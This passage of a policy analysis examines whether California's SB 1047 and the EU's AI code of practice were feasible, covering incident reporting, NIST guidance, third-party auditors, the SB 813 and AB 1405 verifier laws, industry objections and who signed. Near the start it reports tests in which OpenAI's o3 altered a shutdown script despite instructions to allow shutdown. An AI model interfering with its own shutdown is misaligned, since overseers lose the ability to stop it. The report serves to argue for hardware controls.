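The control would still work in an emergency. Even if each employee had only a 50 percent chance of being reached at night, at least two of the ten could be reached about 99 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the accounts fail independently, so it does not apply if an attacker breaks into the system that manages all of them.

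The model may also interfere with its own shutdown. In tests that Palisade Research published in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 altered a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, but they support the committee's idea of putting the control in the hardware, where the model cannot edit it.

### Reporting incidents and looking for them

The incident-reporting rule required a developer to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning facts that gave it reason to believe one had occurred. CalChamber objected in April that incident reporting "would require monitoring of all downstream uses and applications", but the rule did not require such monitoring. If the developer of an open-weight model read that criminals had used a copy to attack a power station, it might have had to file a report, but it did not have to look for such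 attacks.

CalChamber had better grounds for calling the definition of an incident vague. The early text counted a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as an incident, but did not define "unsafe". By June 5, legislators had replaced this with behaviour that materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. The June 5 text also required developers to report on derivatives only if they held or controlled them. From June 20, an incident of any kind counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".

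SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in 2025, and the European code of practice also start the clock when the developer finds out:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Duty to look for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Learning of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours | No general duty to monitor other people's copies |
| SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers must publish how they identify incidents |
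| EU code | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident | From 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms | Review outside sources and make it easier for others to report |

The European code requires the most searching, and suggests sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. Providers must also monitor their models after release, which they can do by collecting feedback, offering rewards for reported faults or searching public forums for signs of misuse. None of these methods requires access to what people do on their own computers.

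American drug companies work under a similar rule. They have to review reports of side effects that reach them from any source, including scientific journals, but they do not follow every patient who takes a drug. They must report serious and unexpected effects within 15 days of receiving the information.

Developers could not comply with a duty to monitor all use of open-weight models, and for hosted models such monitoring would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and ten of them are serious attempts to cause a catastrophe. A filter that detects 90 percent of such attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other conversations would catch nine attempts and raise about 100,000 false alarms. One automatic alert is therefore not enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer would need people or further software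 to investigate.

Under rules based on what a developer knows, one that avoids looking for problems has less to report. SB 1047 partly countered this by requiring developers to reassess their safeguards every year and hire outside auditors. It also required them to take reasonable care to make harmful actions traceable to a model and its derivatives, including copies they did not control. A hosting company can trace these actions through its logs. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on marks in the model's output, which users may be able to remove, or on what investigators find on a seized computer.

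Other people may discover an incident before the developer does. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, so a security firm that found that a frontier model was used in an attack could notify the state directly.

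## Whether standards and qualified auditors existed

SB 1047 would have left developers to write their own safety protocols but required them to consider industry practice and guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Critics objected that the guidance did not exist and that auditors would have no standards to measure against.

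In her August 7 letter from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Lofgren wrote that the bill required firms "to adhere to" voluntary guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist". She added that the bill based its liability provisions on this hypothetical guidance. At the end of the month, two trade groups, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association, told Newsom in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill assumed that standards existed for measuring the risks of frontier models, but that this "is simply not the case". Andreessen Horowitz expected audits to be "challenging" for both auditors and companies without standardised metrics.

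The objection is strong only if no guidance existed, the bill made guidance binding, and legislators should wait for a standard before imposing a duty.

### The guidance available in August 2024

NIST had published a detailed draft less than two weeks before Lofgren wrote. Its U.S. AI Safety Institute was the author of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as AI 800-1, which set out how a developer could manage the risk that people would deliberately misuse a model. The developer would:

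- list who might misuse the model and how, and estimate its abilities in advance from similar models
- decide what level of risk it would not accept for each threat
- protect the weights from theft
- measure the dangerous abilities, using safe tasks that resemble the real ones, and have independent red teams attack the safeguards
- release the model only if the risk was below its chosen level, preferably with a margin
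- watch for misuse afterwards and publish what it had done

Much of this overlaps with the protocol that SB 1047 required. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener cited the draft and the commitments AI companies had made in Seoul that May as evidence against Lofgren's claim. He conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance. The Seoul commitments were weaker evidence than the draft because the companies had mostly promised to write their own safety frameworks.

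But the draft also contains some of the best evidence for Lofgren's side. NIST listed seven obstacles to measuring misuse risk. For example, results on one task may not predict results on a similar-looking one, and the link between a measured ability and actual harm is often unclear. NIST also let each developer decide what level of risk was unacceptable, so two companies could follow every recommendation and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

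| What SB 1047 required | What NIST's July 2024 draft offered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's risks before release | Threat profiles, substitute tasks, red teams | Detailed methods for particular weapons |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Advice to set a limit for each threat and weigh benefits against it | Any common limit |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | Examples, and advice to collect evidence that they work | An accepted way to test them in real conditions |
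| Cover harm by a model acting on its own | Nothing specific, since it dealt with deliberate misuse | Guidance on accidents and misalignment |
| Hire an outside auditor | Suggestions for records to share with outsiders | Instructions for auditors |

MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft and noted its gap on accidents and misalignment. MIRI is a research institute that has long warned about AI systems escaping human control.

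Lofgren was therefore right that the guidance was unfinished and that developers had no standardised evaluation for determining whether a model could cause a critical harm, but she was wrong to imply that they had nothing to work from.

### What became of the draft

NIST released a second version on January 15, 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it drew on comments from more than 70 experts. The revision filled some of the gaps by adding appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and hacking. The AI Alliance, which had opposed SB 1047, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

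NIST's new draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), still described the whole approach as "nascent". NIST warned in a footnote that some of the draft's objectives might be difficult to achieve in full given the state of the science.

Five days after the release, President Trump revoked the executive order that had directed NIST to write such guidelines. The comment period closed in March, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. NIST has apparently never published a final version of the guidelines.

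Later guidance has been narrower. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft, AI 800-2, that covered only automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". A July document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, left out red teaming, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, which a developer would most need to judge a dangerous model. In August the White House finished a voluntary testing framework for advanced models but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

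Britain is at a similar stage. In October the AI Security Institute offered to help companies develop practices that "could later inform formal technical standards" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). It also wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

Wiener had warned Lofgren that insisting on completely clear standards would mean never legislating. A legislature that had adopted that condition in 2024 would still be waiting two years later. Lofgren could fairly answer that the slow progress shows how immature the field was.

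### Whether the bill made guidance binding

Lofgren's word "adhere" was accurate for the early drafts. The February draft required a developer that could not make a positive safety determination to "implement all covered guidance", which included applicable guidance from NIST and the proposed Frontier Model Division, industry best practice, and the standards of recognised bodies. The final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance and practice.

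Neither Lofgren nor Wiener quoted the clause as it stood when they wrote. The stricter verb had probably been removed by then. Andreessen Horowitz attacked the same July text at length five days before Lofgren did, and the only guidelines it objected to were those of an advisory committee on open-source models. Wiener described the bill as "referring to" NIST's standards but did not dispute the word "adhere".

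Developers could have complied even with the February wording, because they cannot breach a duty to implement applicable guidance if nobody has issued any. The difficulty was that "industry best practices" was so broad a term that a developer could have argued with a prosecutor for months over what it covered.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek penalties from a developer whose protocol did not give reasonable assurance, whether or not NIST had published any guidance. The absence of standards was therefore a problem of vagueness, because developers would have known they had a duty but would have had no official explanation of how to meet it.

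After the August amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited the legislators with "great improvements" and welcomed the new public reporting. They no longer claimed that firms would have to follow guidance that did not exist, but they still described the science as underdeveloped. They added that specialists in AI safety disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and instead proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons. This was a better argument than the one in the first letter, because legislators could not answer it by redrafting the bill.

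A duty to "consider" guidance can still have consequences. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that courts and regulators often use non-binding guidelines to decide what is reasonable. A developer that ignored NIST's advice on red teams, and then released a model that helped cause a disaster, would have had to explain why. Commenting on NIST's first draft, SIIA asked the agency to label practices "aspirational" where it could give no technical guidance, perhaps partly because a developer could have cited that label in its defence.

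### Duties that came before their standards

Legislators often impose a duty first and have someone write the standard afterwards. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required outside auditors to report on public companies' internal financial controls. The act also created a board to oversee the auditors and write their rules. The board adopted its standard for these audits in March 2004, and the Securities and Exchange Commission postponed the deadline for companies to comply. Many companies found the audits far too expensive, and in 2007 the board replaced the standard with a simpler one.

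The duty had led to the standard, though at considerable cost and on the second attempt. But auditors started from a framework for internal controls that accounting and finance bodies had published in 1992, and they had long experience of examining company records. NIST's draft could have served as the equivalent framework for SB 1047, but nobody had comparable experience of auditing frontier developers.

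California planned to fill the gap in a similar way. The final bill directed a state agency to issue binding rules for audits by January 2027 and to update them every year. But the audits would have begun in January 2026, so auditors in the first year would have had only a general instruction to follow best practice. The legislature could have avoided this by reversing the two dates.

Writing a standard into law too early carries a different danger, because companies then optimize for the standard itself. For about two decades, the European Union measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions with a fixed laboratory driving cycle, and carmakers learned to do well on it. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by about 9 percent in 2001 and 42 percent in 2015. The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017.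 A law that named particular AI benchmarks in 2024 would probably have become outdated much faster, because models have already outgrown many of them and developers can train on similar questions.

SB 1047 did not specify a test but referred to NIST and industry practice in general terms, which, as Wiener argued, let the requirements change with the field. But the comparison with industry practice could have kept standards low. If every large developer had tested its safeguards for only a week before release, any of them could have cited the others in its defence, although the final bill would not have made that defence conclusive.

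A legislature has to trade clarity against flexibility. If the law requires developers to follow a specific standard, they know what to do, but they may be doing the wrong thing for years. A duty to use reasonable care and consider the latest guidance adapts more easily, but it leaves developers with the uncertainty that SB 1047's critics complained about.

### What an auditor would have checked

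The final bill required the auditor to assess whether the developer had complied with its duties, report any failures, and examine the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The auditor did not have to certify that the model was safe.

Suppose a developer's protocol requires it to run 200 biology tasks every month and to withhold the model if it completes more than 40. An auditor can inspect the logs to see whether the developer ran the tasks every month, how many the model completed, and whether anybody released the model after it exceeded the limit. The auditor needs access to records and some technical skill, but no new research. It takes specialists in biology and in model testing to judge whether 40 is a sensible limit, or whether the tasks measure anything that would help a criminal.

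Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about missing metrics therefore applied to only part of an auditor's work. The firm also wrote of metrics "across different industries and applications", but the bill's auditors would not have needed such broad metrics because they would have dealt with a few developers and a short list of critical harms.

However, the audit could not have been only a check of paperwork. One of the developer's duties was not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so an auditor reporting on compliance would have needed some opinion on whether the developer had met it. The bill did not specify what that opinion had to cover, and a cautious auditor might have reported only on whether the developer's reasoning was complete and honest.

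Auditors also need access to the developer's documents and models. The final bill entitled them to unredacted documents as necessary, and let developers remove trade secrets from the published version of the audit report. The redactions partly addressed Andreessen Horowitz's fear that competitors could obtain confidential material through a public records request. The bill did not expressly require developers to let auditors run their own tests on the model, which an auditor would want to do before trusting a developer's scores.

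### Who could do the work

In 2024 the necessary skills were spread among organisations that each had only some of them. Large accounting firms knew how to examine internal controls, and some were already auditing the biggest online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, but they had little experience of testing a model for weapons skills. METR and Apollo Research had that experience, but each had at most a few dozen staff. The British government's institute had started with £100 million and employed about 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Its American counterpart had about $10 million for the year. Both institutes could test models, but companies could not hire either as an auditor.

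The number of audits would also have been small. No publicly known model had yet passed the bill's computing threshold, and perhaps half a dozen companies were likely to train one that large soon. If each audit had taken five specialists three months, six audits would have needed

6 × 5 × 3/12 = 7.5 person-years

of work annually. That was a large demand on so small a field, but a mixed team of accountants and model testers could have met it, particularly with more than a year to prepare. The shortage of auditors was a good reason to phase the duty in. It did not make audits impossible.

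By 2026 many more people were doing this work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were using outside evaluators more, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. CAISI tests models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to a NIST presentation (2026). In May, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*.

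Most of this testing happens at the developer's invitation. The developer decides what outsiders may see and for how long, and sometimes whether they may publish, as when Anthropic kept a veto over METR's 2026 review. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and a large group of colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest corresponds roughly to existing outside tests with limited access, and the highest would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that do not trust each other. Without such a scale, readers of an audit report can't easily tell whether the auditors spent a week testing through an API or months inside the company.

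Independence is harder to secure when the company chooses its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by developers or vendors they select. This leaves out government testing, although companies also take part in that voluntarily. The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and collect fees from companies that opted in.

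A simple calculation shows why the assignment matters. Suppose a developer has a poor protocol, and any given auditor has a 70 percent chance of objecting to it. If the clearinghouse assigns one auditor, the protocol passes 30 percent of the time. If the developer can sound out three auditors and hire the most lenient, it passes whenever at least one of them would approve:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

The effect is smaller if auditors share a clear standard and so tend to agree, which is another cost of not having one.

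Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent for an AI audit clearinghouse. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities. The final law ordered the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up such a system. An opt-in clearinghouse for AI would also need developers to volunteer for stricter auditors than they could choose themselves.

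### California's private verifiers

California returned to the question of auditors after Newsom's veto. Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) drew on what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called "regulatory markets". In their version, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private bodies to achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from one of these bodies, which compete to find better methods. The government withdraws the licence of any body that lets standards slip.

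The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by such a body some protection in lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the verifiers. Fathom is a non-profit and, according to its *Open Letter*, takes no corporate donations, but it would still have helped design a system in which it wanted to work. CalChamber opposed the bill, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people in the kind of lawsuit that certification would have made harder to win.

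By spring 2026, legislators had added a state commission to approve the verifiers. Slides from AI Among Humans, a reading group, quote a draft under which the commission would assess whether an applicant's plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", based partly on how rigorous its evaluations were. Participation was voluntary for developers. Because each verifier proposes its own methods, this arrangement can start without a finished standard. But the commission must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, which requires much the same expertise that critics said nobody had.

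Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), on September 9, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets the criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, which is the more modest kind of audit and requires the least new science.

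The laws evidently do not require developers to hire auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a registry and a framework for organisations that "can" assess AI systems, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that there is such a requirement.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both measures. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol from January 2027, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and this timetable suggests that legislators took the shortage of standards seriously. Under a 2025 draft by the California Legislature, auditors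 were also to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", the kind of open-ended reference that critics had disliked in SB 1047.

On December 7, Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on a proposed Assure Act that would make audits compulsory and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. If it passes before the registry opens, California will again have required audits before settling who is qualified to do them.

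## Objections to the drafts of the European code of practice

The drafters of the European code of practice also wanted outsiders to assess the most capable models, and companies objected to this and much else. On February 4, 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said at a company event in Brussels that the code imposed "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements". The strictest part of the code would have applied to Meta if it signed, because it had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, well above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

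### What Kaplan objected to

Reporters quoted the interview in slightly different words. The version above comes from Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*, while Graham Turner's *EU’s AI Rules Facing Big Tech Backlash Ahead of Paris Summit* has "technically unfeasible". Kroet's *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (2025) has the longest quotation. There Kaplan complains of rules that "go beyond the AI Act in ways that are, frankly, unworkable", and adds that Meta would not sign the current draft. Stieffatre's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025) relays a further complaint from Bloomberg, that the code put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models. Meta's *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025) summarises the conversation in a few lines and does not mention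 the code.

Kaplan does not name a measure in any of these accounts. His remark about open-source models is the best clue to what he meant, and it can be compared with the draft that was current when he spoke, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from December 2024. That draft set out broad commitments, more detailed measures under each, and "key performance indicators", many of them numerical targets. The chairs called the indicators preliminary.

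Two of the measures fit his complaint well. The first required providers that only published a model or licensed it to businesses, without building their own products on it, to enforce their licence terms so that each licensee tested the model inside a realistic system. The tests had to meet the provider's own standard of rigour, with some allowance for the licensee's resources. The second required providers that could not otherwise learn enough about how people used their models to make licensees share key evidence about systemic risks. A matching indicator set a target of 50 percent of licensees reporting "actionable evidence" about the most serious of these risks.

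No developer could have met this target for a popular open-weight model. Anyone who downloads a Llama model, for example, accepts Meta's licence and becomes a licensee. With a million licensees, the target would have required 500,000 useful reports. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people. Meta could have afforded that, but it could not have obtained the reports, because most licensees use a model to write code or summarise documents and never come across evidence about biological weapons. Meta also cannot identify or reach many of the people who run copies of its models.

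The rest of the draft made more allowance for open releases. Providers had to plan for withdrawing a model only "where not openly released". They no longer had to protect the weights from theft once they published them, and an open-source release counted as a way of giving outside researchers access. Kaplan may also have been thinking of the copyright measures, which other companies called unworkable. His description was accurate for at least one target in the December draft, but he applied it to the whole code.

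### How the safety measures changed

The chairs cut the safety part of the code from 19 commitments in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. According to LexisNexis (2025), the third draft, published in March, also removed the performance indicators and gave providers more room to decide how to reach the code's safety aims. That draft came out five weeks after Kaplan spoke, and the indicators it dropped were the targets that best fit his complaint.

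| Measure | Second draft (December 2024) | Industry's objection | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | For the gravest risks, engineering hours equal to 75% of those on the largest non-safety project | Locks in current methods and discourages automation | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches what misusers could do; no target for hours |
| Testing the model within AI systems | Test for planned uses; if the provider builds no systems, make licensees test | Belongs to the companies that build the systems | Test under conditions that match expected use |
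| Outside assessors before release | Required for some risks, unless the provider can find nobody qualified | Bottlenecks, exposure of trade secrets, no basis in the AI Act | Required unless the model is about as safe as a suitable existing one, or a search finds nobody qualified |
| Outside research after release | "Secure and non-restrictive access" to closed models | Far beyond current practice | Adequate free access for an adequate number of evaluators, with exceptions |
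| Monitoring after release | Several methods, including reports from licensees | Privacy, and conflict with rules that bind customers | A choice of methods; no target for licensees |
| Review of the safety framework | Every six months | Paperwork that diverts safety staff | Every 12 months, though providers must update reports on their most capable models every six |
| Security of the weights | Resist well-resourced criminals and insiders, using listed controls | Too prescriptive | Provider sets a goal that covers such attackers, and may use equivalent controls |

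The first draft, of November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk that every signatory had to consider. The second listed five: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. The chairs said they had chosen these by considering, among other things, whether methods for assessing a risk "exist or can reasonably be developed", so they had considered feasibility before industry raised it. They acknowledged that providers might be able to assess some risks but not reduce them. The third draft made discrimination optional, and the final text kept the other four.

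The AI Act itself requires state-of-the-art model evaluations, so the code could only define what that meant. The second draft defined a state-of-the-art evaluation as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators available. Nobody regularly polls these researchers, so a provider would have had to guess what they thought. The draft also set a target that 80 percent of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier meet this definition, and it called for half of that tier's evaluations to have been reproduced.

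The target for elicitation was harder still to interpret. In the measure itself, signatories promised roughly to match the elicitation effort on their leading non-safety research. But the indicator compared hours spent on elicitation with all the engineering hours on the largest non-safety project, and set the target at an *average* of 75 percent. If the average was taken over separate evaluations, a provider with ten of them would have needed

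10 × 0.75 = 7.5

times as many hours as its largest project used. If the chairs meant all the evaluations together, it would have needed three-quarters as many. The first reading is absurd and the second merely expensive, and the draft did not rule out either.

The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) still expects providers to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with a less advanced method. This exception resembles the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility" in the early drafts of SB 1047, but failing to meet it has less serious consequences. A provider that cannot rule out a risk has to use better methods, and may still release the model if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

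Under the first draft, as quoted by The Decoder, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and suitable third parties. Providers objected that there were too few qualified assessors, that the measure might become a system of official pre-approval, and that outside testing was often unnecessary. The first objection concerns feasibility, and it is fair because the field of qualified assessors was as small in Europe as in California.

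In the second draft, the chairs addressed the scarcity of qualified assessors. They required outside assessment only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond those already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the work itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own tests and explain why. The final text kept this exception, so a shortage of assessors alone cannot put a provider in breach. As an example of an adequate search, it gives a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

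The Act's preamble mentions internal *or* independent external testing, "as appropriate", so a company could still object on legal grounds that legislators had left the choice to providers.

Under the second draft, a provider had to define tiers of risk, including one it considered unacceptable, and justify where it set that threshold. It then had to describe the safeguards that would bring the risk down to an acceptable level, or state that such safeguards "do not yet exist". A provider could therefore fulfil this measure while admitting that it did not know how to make a dangerous model safe, but it could not then release the model, because it also had to set conditions for halting development and deployment when its safeguards were not good enough.

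The final text requires measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Providers may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk. They may proceed with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. As in NIST's guidelines, each provider still sets its own limit for acceptable risk, which makes it easier to comply with the measure but harder to compare results between providers.

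On safeguards, the chairs conceded in the second draft that the field had "few established solutions that are known to work". They listed six kinds of safeguard that providers were encouraged to consider. Five were familiar, such as filtering training data or limiting access to vetted users. The sixth, "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", was not scientifically possible for any frontier model then and still isn't, but a provider could consider it without adopting it.

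The final wording on safeguards is more demanding for a company like Meta. It requires them to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. No open-weight developer had such a safeguard in July 2025. But providers may take their release strategy into account, and their duty is to reach an acceptable level of risk, so the provider of a model as limited as gpt-oss could comply without one.

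The commitment to report incidents drew little opposition. Respondents welcomed it in the first draft and mostly wanted clearer definitions. The second draft let providers choose detection methods that suited their business and asked them to report incidents without undue delay. The final code added fixed deadlines, one of the few places where the text became stricter.

### What the companies and trade bodies complained about

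Two unsigned papers on the second draft, both published in the German parliament's lobby register, show in more detail what industry wanted changed. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* makes eight main complaints, and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* makes seven. By subject, they divide as follows:

| Subject | First paper | Second paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
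| Safety and security measures | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Documentation and disclosure | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety measures therefore drew the most complaints, but hardly any were about technical infeasibility. The first paper objects that targets for engineering hours would keep companies using today's methods when they should be developing tools to automate red teaming. It argues that reports every six months would take safety engineers away from research. It also argues for keeping outside evaluators under the usual restrictions and leaving the testing of finished AI systems to the companies that build them. These objections are about staff time, flexibility and who should be responsible for testing. The objection to engineering-hour targets is also sound on safety grounds, because a provider that found a faster way to elicit a model's abilities would have scored worse.

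Only the second paper uses the words "technically infeasible", and only once, about a requirement to disclose when the developer had collected the data for its previous models. That requirement came from the AI Office's template for summarising training data, which is separate from the code. The paper calls some of the copyright provisions "unworkable" because providers would have to respect opt-outs that rightsholders had made through third parties. It also calls the safety requirements "legally and technically unsound", without specifying which ones or why.

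The complaints look quite different from Kaplan's summary when sorted by the senses of infeasibility distinguished earlier. Nobody alleged a catch-22 like the one in California. The second paper came closest to calling something impossible in principle when it asked the chairs to list only risks that providers can reduce effectively in the model itself. This echoes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on how a model is used. Claims that methods did not yet exist were rare. Providers had made this claim about outside assessors, and the first paper noted that there was no standard way to measure the computing power people use to run a model. The complaint about copyright checks was partly about vagueness. Most of the rest concerned cost, trade secrets or excessive detail.

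The other common complaint was that the code went beyond the AI Act. This complaint does not concern feasibility, since a company may be able to do things the law does not require. According to Stieffatre, eight digital trade associations based their joint statement of January 2025 on it. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the code a "step in the wrong direction" and singled out its provisions on copyright and third-party testing as redundant or too demanding.

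None of these critics relied on the argument that models are too poorly understood to test. The chairs had listed a "lack of explainability" among the sources of risk that providers should consider, so an opaque model called for more assessment. No measure in the second draft required a provider to explain how its model worked. Two papers and a few public statements are a small sample, since the first draft alone drew 354 submissions. But the black-box argument is also absent from the chairs' summaries of the feedback that led them to change each commitment.

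An article in Tech Policy Press answered industry much as Wiener had answered his critics. It pointed out that the strictest rules affected only a handful of companies, many of which already followed the Seoul safety commitments and had published their own frameworks. This is good evidence that they could write a framework and run evaluations, but not that they could meet the licensee target, which went well beyond the Seoul commitments.

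### Critics who wanted a stricter code

Researchers, civil society groups and some legislators thought the drafts demanded too little. Providers objected to compulsory outside testing, while other respondents urged the chairs to require it before every release. Pulse Z, a small European outlet, reported on an open letter that asked for mandatory independent checks, more time to examine risky systems, and clear limits beyond which a model would be too dangerous to use.

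These demands varied in difficulty. A provider can delay a release to give testers more time, and can hire outside evaluators if enough of them exist. A common danger limit requires agreement on how well test scores predict real harm, which neither NIST nor the companies had. The chairs had hoped for tiers on a comparable scale across signatories "where possible", but let each provider set its own.

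The third draft angered some of the people who had negotiated the AI Act. Fortune (2025) reported that a group of European lawmakers accused the drafters of presenting mandatory duties, including some testing of models, as "entirely voluntary", which they called dangerous and undemocratic. They opposed changes such as moving illegal discrimination to the optional list of risks. The chairs could reply that providers still had to look for risks beyond the compulsory ones, but a company with little time will start with the compulsory list.

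Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* gave the same draft a mixed review. The company, which hosts open models and had criticised SB 1047's definition of reasonable assurance, praised the new measure on deciding which risks are acceptable. But it regretted that the chairs had reduced the transparency requirements, which smaller developers depend on, and had permanently included two categories of systemic risk that it considered among the most problematic. Companies favouring open models therefore wanted different things from the code.

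Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defended regulating models by comparing them to car engines. She said regulators set safety standards for an engine rather than certifying each vehicle that uses it. CalChamber had used engines to argue the opposite, that a manufacturer cannot be responsible for what others build. The two comparisons are compatible, because an engine maker can be responsible for faults in the engine without being responsible for every driver.

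By June, critics were objecting to companies' access to the drafting process as well as to the code's content. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting, in which nearly 1,000 stakeholders were taking part. If so, the last changes reflected what those companies were willing to sign as well as what was technically possible, and readers cannot distinguish the two influences from the wording alone.

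### Who signed and who refused

The chairs missed the Act's deadline of May 2, 2025, by more than two months. In early July, shortly before the final code appeared, the heads of several large European companies asked for a two-year pause. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that they were worried about the Act's complexity and Europe's competitiveness, which are again objections about cost.

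Most leading Western developers signed within weeks:

| Company | Decision | Stated reasons or reservations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Wanted compliance to be simple for Europe's start-ups |
| Mistral | Signed | Had joined calls to delay the Act |
| Anthropic | Signed | Supported the code's emphasis on transparency and safety frameworks |
| Google | Signed | Feared slower development of AI in Europe |
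| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Called the copyright rules overreach and other parts harmful to innovation |
| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the scope of the Act |

Microsoft, Amazon and IBM also signed. The large Chinese developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

OpenAI regarded the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Google had been one of the code's loudest critics in February. On July 30 it announced that it would sign, as Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) reported, and Walker noted that other American developers were doing the same. He thought the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but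 he still worried about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets.

Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* describes both companies as having strong reservations, but xAI's were about the chapters on copyright and transparency, which it refused to sign. It signed the chapter that covers model evaluations, outside assessors and risk thresholds. xAI would have had little reason to sign only that chapter if it believed those measures were technically impossible.

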